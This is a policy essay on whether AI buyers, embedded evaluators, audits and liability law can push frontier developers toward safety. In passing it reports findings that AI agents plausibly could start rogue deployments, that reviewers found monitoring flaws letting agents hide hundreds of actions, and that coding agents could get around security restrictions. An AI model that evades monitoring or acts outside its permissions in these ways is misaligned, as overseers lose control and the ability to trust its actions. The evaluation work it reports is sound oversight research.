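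Anthropic and Accenture were already close commercial partners. In December 2025 they formed a joint business group, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Together they sell a service that helps companies adopt Claude for writing software and develop products for banks, hospitals and governments. In March 2026 Accenture announced a security product that runs on Claude. Accenture expected its work with AI partners such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir to more than double in a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*.

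On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter about what independence requires. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, their minimum conditions are that frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should not have other significant business with them, and its pay should not depend on what it finds. Accenture fails the condition about other business. Nothing published suggests that its fee depends on its findings, but reporting that Claude was dangerous could still reduce demand for services that thousands of its staff provide.

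Anthropic can make a reasonable case for choosing Accenture. It says Accenture understands how businesses use AI, and few organisations could supply enough people quickly. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic planned to name other evaluators and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. If several evaluators examine the same company and all publish their reports, a lenient one is easier to notice.

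Anthropic was also talking to METR, a non-profit research organisation that tests AI models, about METR taking part with its own money. The Straits Times reports that METR faces the same complaint from some critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, who think it is too close to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. METR says that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it. That looks like a better arrangement than Accenture's, though people who understand frontier models well enough to judge them will often know the people who build them.

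Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now but says the money should eventually come from a shared fund or from governments. In the Gujarat experiment, a central fund was one of the changes that made auditors more truthful. Anthropic admits there are no agreed standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they report it, which matters as much as who pays. METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 covered whether the model could speed up AI research but not whether it follows its intended goals. Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed both the scope and the editing, but an evaluator with a weaker reputation to protect might not.

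The White House later obtained a broader promise, a voluntary accord on AI safety that the president and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the companies agreed to monitor their models during training as well as after release, and to make sure the models don't break into other systems. Each company also agreed to bring in an outside auditor, put an independent committee of its board in charge and have an internal team check these controls. The accord names no common auditor or method, so each company can choose its own.

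The accord doesn't make any of this a condition of federal purchasing. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) suggests that such promises can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A customer could use that now by asking a developer for its auditor's latest report before renewing a contract, though the developer may not have one yet.

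## Do frontier AI markets share the conditions that worked elsewhere?

The market for frontier AI largely shares the conditions under which buyers made suppliers safer when the risk is an everyday failure, such as an error, a data leak or an unauthorised action in a customer's systems. It lacks the most important of those conditions for severe AI risk. Customers would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, and they have not penalised developers for careless internal work. Much of the danger may also arise inside the developer, before there is a product to sell.

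The table rates the market on the seven conditions from the earlier comparison of fifteen cases.

| Condition | Everyday failures | Severe AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer bears the loss | yes | no |
| Buyers few or act together | partly | no |
| Suppliers can be replaced | yes | partly |
| Danger can be inspected | partly | partly |
| Inspection independent and shared | partly | partly |
| Refusal has a real cost | yes | no |
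| Law stands behind it | partly | partly |

These ratings are judgements, but they closely resemble those for Gap's factory audits. The AI market's ratings for everyday failures differ by one step on two conditions from those for Gap's programme after mid-2016, when factories that failed audits began to lose orders and then improved. Its ratings for severe AI risk differ by one step on two conditions from those for the programme before mid-2016, when failing an audit had almost no consequences and factories that failed did no better on their next one.

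### Who would pay for a catastrophe?

If a coding agent deletes a company's database, the company bears most of the loss. Some everyday harm falls on others, such as patients whose hospital leaks their records through an AI tool. But lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity pass much of that cost back to the hospital, as they did with restaurant chains that served bad meat.

A catastrophe is different because most of the loss could fall on people other than the developer's largest customers. Suppose a precaution inside a developer would cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. The precaution is worth $1 billion a year to society. If each of the developer's 250 largest customers would lose $500 million in the disaster, the precaution is worth $500,000 a year to each of them and $125 million a year to all of them together.

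If the precaution costs $50 million a year, the 250 customers would gain by splitting the bill. But none would pay for it alone, and each would prefer that the others pay, because the precaution also protects customers who don't contribute. If it costs $300 million, the customers would refuse to buy it even if they acted together, although it would save society more than three times its cost. By contrast, a limit on what an agent can do in one bank's systems protects the bank that asks for it, so safeguards against everyday failures can spread one contract at a time.

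Customers do have something to lose from smaller crises. A serious accident could lead to a longer shutdown than the export controls of June 2026 did, and a company that relies on Claude has good reason to avoid that. But it can protect itself more cheaply by keeping a second supplier ready, which doesn't protect anyone outside the company.

Governments have more reason than private buyers to care about preventing a catastrophe, because they answer to the people it would harm. But they also buy AI for military use, where they may want fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon did.

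### How much pressure can customers apply?

AI customers have not organised as clothing brands did in Bangladesh. This matters less for everyday failures, because thousands of companies ask for the same security reports without coordinating. Customers have made no public joint demand about severe AI risk. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could change that quickly because they resell so much of Anthropic's AI, but they have mixed interests.

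Customers unhappy with a model's errors can usually switch to a rival model, though some depend heavily on one supplier. Switching does less to reduce severe AI risk because rival developers share many of the same dangers. In early 2026 METR examined the most capable models in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing. Developers may still differ in how well they would detect and stop one, so switching might help a little.

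A developer that refused to provide a security report or promise to keep customers' data out of training would lose many business customers. The main reason to doubt this is that Anthropic's sales kept growing in a year when it disclosed several security failures. Refusing buyers' demands about severe AI risk currently costs developers almost nothing, because new customers quickly replace those who leave, though this could change if growth slows.

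### Can anyone inspect the danger?

Customers can try a model on their own work, limit what an agent can access and read logs of what it did. These checks will catch many common errors but may miss rare ones. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results often tell researchers little about how a model behaves outside the test.

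Customers can't check for severe AI risk themselves because the developer holds the evidence, but outsiders with access can find faults. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 to examine how the company monitors its own agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers haven't verified this. It is harder to tell whether a model has harmful aims than to find flaws in a monitoring system.

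Existing inspections are only partly independent. The developer chooses and pays for the security reports that its customers share. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and it publishes them. This arrangement is better than most private audits in other industries, although METR still needs the developer's permission to see internal information.

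### What the law adds

Contracts, data-protection rules and bank supervision support customers who complain about everyday failures, though the OCC's new framework for banks creates no requirements. For severe AI risk, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) reports that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI require developers to plan how they will manage the risks of internal use and to report on them. Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026) describes an Illinois bill, S.B. 315, as the first state requirement for yearly independent audits of frontier models.

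These laws may not cover some models that developers use internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that the boundary between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is unclear, so a developer could run a model in its daily operations and treat that use as research.

### Danger before anything is sold

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* explains that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. They also use versions of released models with fewer safety filters or wider access. If a developer releases a new model every three months and uses each one internally for two months first, then for two-thirds of the year customers cannot buy or test its most capable model.

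*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that developers' internal use of AI models shapes everything that comes later. If developers use their best models to speed up AI research, their internal choices affect which products exist and how soon. When a released product misbehaves, the public can see the problem and complain, and companies often improve it, but this pressure is absent when a model is used only inside the developer.

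*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of internal use "appears absent". That is no longer true, given the new state laws and METR's work. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds that policymakers and the public lack the information to judge the risks, partly because existing rules don't specify what developers should disclose.

AI customers could set conditions on this internal work, as clothing brands do for factories. They could, for example, require a developer to monitor its internal agents.

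A clothing factory earns nothing until someone buys the clothes, while an AI developer benefits from an unreleased model as soon as the model can write code and run experiments. If a customer's safety condition slowed this work, the developer might reasonably decide that faster research was worth more than the contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., don't prioritise selling to outsiders.

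### Do safeguards built for customers spread inside the developer?

A developer's own engineers use many of the tools it sells, so if banks insist on a system that records everything an agent does, the developer might use the same system on its internal agents. Suppliers of accessible technology did something similar when they made one version for all their customers.

Developers monitor their own agents. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring while METR and Redwood tested it, and METR's *Featured Research* lists a March 2026 test of Anthropic's internal monitoring. But there is little evidence that customers caused this, and developers have their own reasons to watch agents that can change their code.

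Fixes may sometimes spread in the other direction. METR and Redwood found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to get around security restrictions and act with all of their user's permissions. OpenAI also sells Codex, so a fix could protect customers too if their version had the same weakness.

Other evidence counts against the idea. According to OpenAI, the protections in the normal ChatGPT setup make break-ins much rarer, but OpenAI did not use them in the tests that went wrong. Developers often need to test models without the usual safeguards, and OpenAI gave METR such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR (2026).

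How well a safeguard spreads probably depends on what it does:

- **Monitoring** spreads most easily, because software that flags suspicious actions can work in a bank or in a developer's own systems.
- **Access limits** spread less easily. A customer service agent needs few permissions, but a research agent is useful because it can change code and start experiments.
- **Incident reporting** may not spread at all. A customer's contract might require the developer to report a leak of that customer's data, but an internal incident that affects no customer would trigger no report.

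### A shared inspection scheme for AI buyers

Large customers could copy the oil companies' tanker inspections by forming an association that accredits inspectors and shares their reports on developers. Inspectors could ask how a developer uses its own models internally, including whether it monitors its agents and whether staff can switch the monitoring off.

After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs set up an association to inspect and insure boilers (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). It became the first TÜV, a name several German inspection companies still use. The boiler owners probably had more reason to pay for inspections than AI customers do, since the boilers were on their own premises.

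Cost should not be an obstacle. If inspecting a developer cost $20 million a year and 250 large customers split the bill equally, each would pay $80,000, which is less than 1% of a $10 million annual AI budget. Getting access is harder, because a developer can turn inspectors away unless enough customers insist.

Competition law is a more serious problem. Each oil company reduces its legal risk by deciding alone which ships to hire. This works because a company that hires a bad ship may have its own oil and name involved in a spill. An AI customer that ignores a bad report bears almost none of the extra risk, so it might choose the cheaper or better model.

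AI customers would therefore need something closer to the Bangladesh Accord, in which members agreed to stop buying from factories that refused repairs. But competition law makes a joint refusal to buy risky. Including the cloud companies would make it riskier, because Google and Microsoft would be helping to decide whether customers should stop buying from their rivals. Lawmakers could exempt safety agreements and have a regulator check that members didn't use them to push down prices or exclude competitors.

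A strict scheme could also push some customers towards less careful suppliers. A company that doesn't want to wait for an inspection could avoid the scheme by running a model with published weights on its own computers, much as owners of old tankers can now work for buyers who don't ask for inspections.

Reports would also go out of date faster than they do for ships. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks of a change to a model. It recommends that each report state the conditions under which its findings hold, and that a certificate lapse when those conditions change.

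### Independent audits of whole developers

Auditors could examine the developer as a whole instead of one product. Their work would cover internal use, computer security and how managers make decisions about safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that testing a single model can give a false picture, because harm can come from a model that the company never releases. It proposes four levels of audit:

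1. **Level 1** matches the best current practice, in which auditors mostly test particular systems and rely heavily on what the company provides. It is the recommended minimum for frontier AI.
2. **Level 2** gives auditors more confidential information and covers the whole company. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
3. **Levels 3 and 4** would require auditors to check much more for themselves. At level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Neither is possible yet, partly because a small act, such as copying a model onto a USB stick, could undermine everything else the auditors checked.

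A bank could require its supplier to pass a level 2 audit before renewing a contract. The closest precedent is financial auditing, where an investor relies on an outside firm that has seen the company's confidential accounts. But Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. After several accounting scandals, Congress created a body to oversee auditors, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends something similar for AI.

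Developers have started giving outsiders internal access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have offices, company computers and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly.

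In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will look at OpenAI's largest training run that uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Apollo will study whether models might secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it.

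Assessors have less access than employees do. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. That could discourage employees from reporting bad news. OpenAI says there are no standards for this work yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

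In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but points out that the programme falls short of Altman's September promise of employee-level access.

There is a real risk that developers will capture their auditors, because developers choose who audits them. An auditor that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient even if it takes no money from them. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's published evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

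Developers reasonably fear that an auditor who sees their methods could reveal them to a competitor. But if developers control what auditors publish, customers can't tell a clean report from a censored one. Anthropic's terms for METR handle this problem fairly well, because METR can at least tell readers when it disagrees with a redaction.

*Frontier AI Auditing* has many authors who work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, and who may therefore benefit from demand for audits. The paper acknowledges that audits are expensive and that a careful developer could lose business if its rivals avoid them. That risk is a good reason for a law that covers every frontier developer. Customers could also help by asking all their suppliers for the same level of audit.

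### Safety review as a condition of government contracts

In May 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked President Trump to make safety testing a condition of federal contracts. Its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) proposes to cover any developer that spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past year, or that earns at least $500 million a year from AI. The group prefers to define coverage by company because technical definitions of a dangerous model quickly become outdated.

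NIST and its AI testing centre would develop the tests. To qualify for federal contracts, a developer would have to complete the tests and get approval to release its model. The group wants the tests to cover hacking and weapons of mass destruction first, and wants to consider adding other areas, including AI research and "high impact internal deployment". The proposal copies FedRAMP's approach.

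Trump's June order set up voluntary testing and ruled out licensing. Agencies may still be able to adopt a contract condition, which is not a licence because a developer could refuse it and still sell to everyone else.

A developer that sells little to the government would lose little revenue by refusing a government purchasing condition. A condition that also applied to federal contractors would put much more pressure on the developer.

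The government would also be judging companies it has disputes with. An official angry at a developer for refusing a military request could hold up its next model. The letter proposes that reviewers step aside when their agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the company. That might have kept the Pentagon from reviewing Anthropic in 2026, but it would not protect a developer if the White House pressured other agencies. The opposite problem is also likely, because an agency that already depends on a product may approve it despite doubts, as happened with Microsoft's GCC High.

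The letter calls checks before release "necessary but insufficient", citing a case of unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos model. It therefore asks for incident reporting whether or not a model is on sale.

In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation went further. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes binding federal safety standards, which would apply even to developers with no government customers. Developers would also have to report every quarter on how well people oversee AI that does AI research, and disclose important changes within four business days.

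### Liability for buyers

A law could make companies that buy AI systems liable for harm the systems cause to outsiders if the companies did not check the supplier properly. This would give buyers a direct financial reason to prevent other people's losses. In the earlier example, a buyer who would bear 5 million of a 100 million loss did not ask for a precaution that costs 0.3 million a year. If the law made the buyer responsible for another 30 million, the precaution would reduce its expected losses by 0.35 million a year, which is more than the precaution costs.

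Precedents for buyer liability include the Erika ruling against Total and the lawsuits that made restaurant chains care about the safety of their suppliers' meat. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that courts have not settled what counts as reasonable care, so a company could later face a negligence claim over a decision that seemed acceptable at the time. An independent audit would help the company show that it took reasonable care. Buyer liability would therefore increase demand for audits, though some customers would probably want the cheapest report a court would accept.

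Buyer liability works best when the harm comes through the buyer's own use of the product. The oil that polluted Brittany came from a ship Total had hired. If an unreleased model caused a disaster during a test, a hospital that uses the developer's other products to write letters would have had nothing to do with it. Making the hospital pay would be unfair, and it probably couldn't pay much.

Lawmakers could instead require customers to pay into a compensation fund like the one for oil spills, but charge them less if their supplier passed an independent audit. If the discount were 0.5% of customers' spending and Anthropic passed, its customers would together save about $340 million a year at the company's recent rate of sales. This would reward careful developers without a joint boycott, but it would depend on auditors being hard to fool.

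Buyer liability could also favour the largest developers, because a small company that can't check a developer itself would choose the best-known one. It would also put companies at a disadvantage against competitors in countries that let them use any model. Small customers could rely on a shared report about each developer, but only governments could remove the disadvantage against foreign competitors, by agreeing to apply similar rules.

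Some American politicians want to reduce AI developers' liability. In May 2026, Representative Sam Liccardo outlined a bill under which the government would identify models that meet the industry's best safety practices, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). The bill would protect those models' developers from state liability laws. This would reward developers for meeting a standard, but it could leave victims without compensation if the standard were weak. Victims might then sue the companies that used the models, which would give those companies a reason to check what the standard covered.
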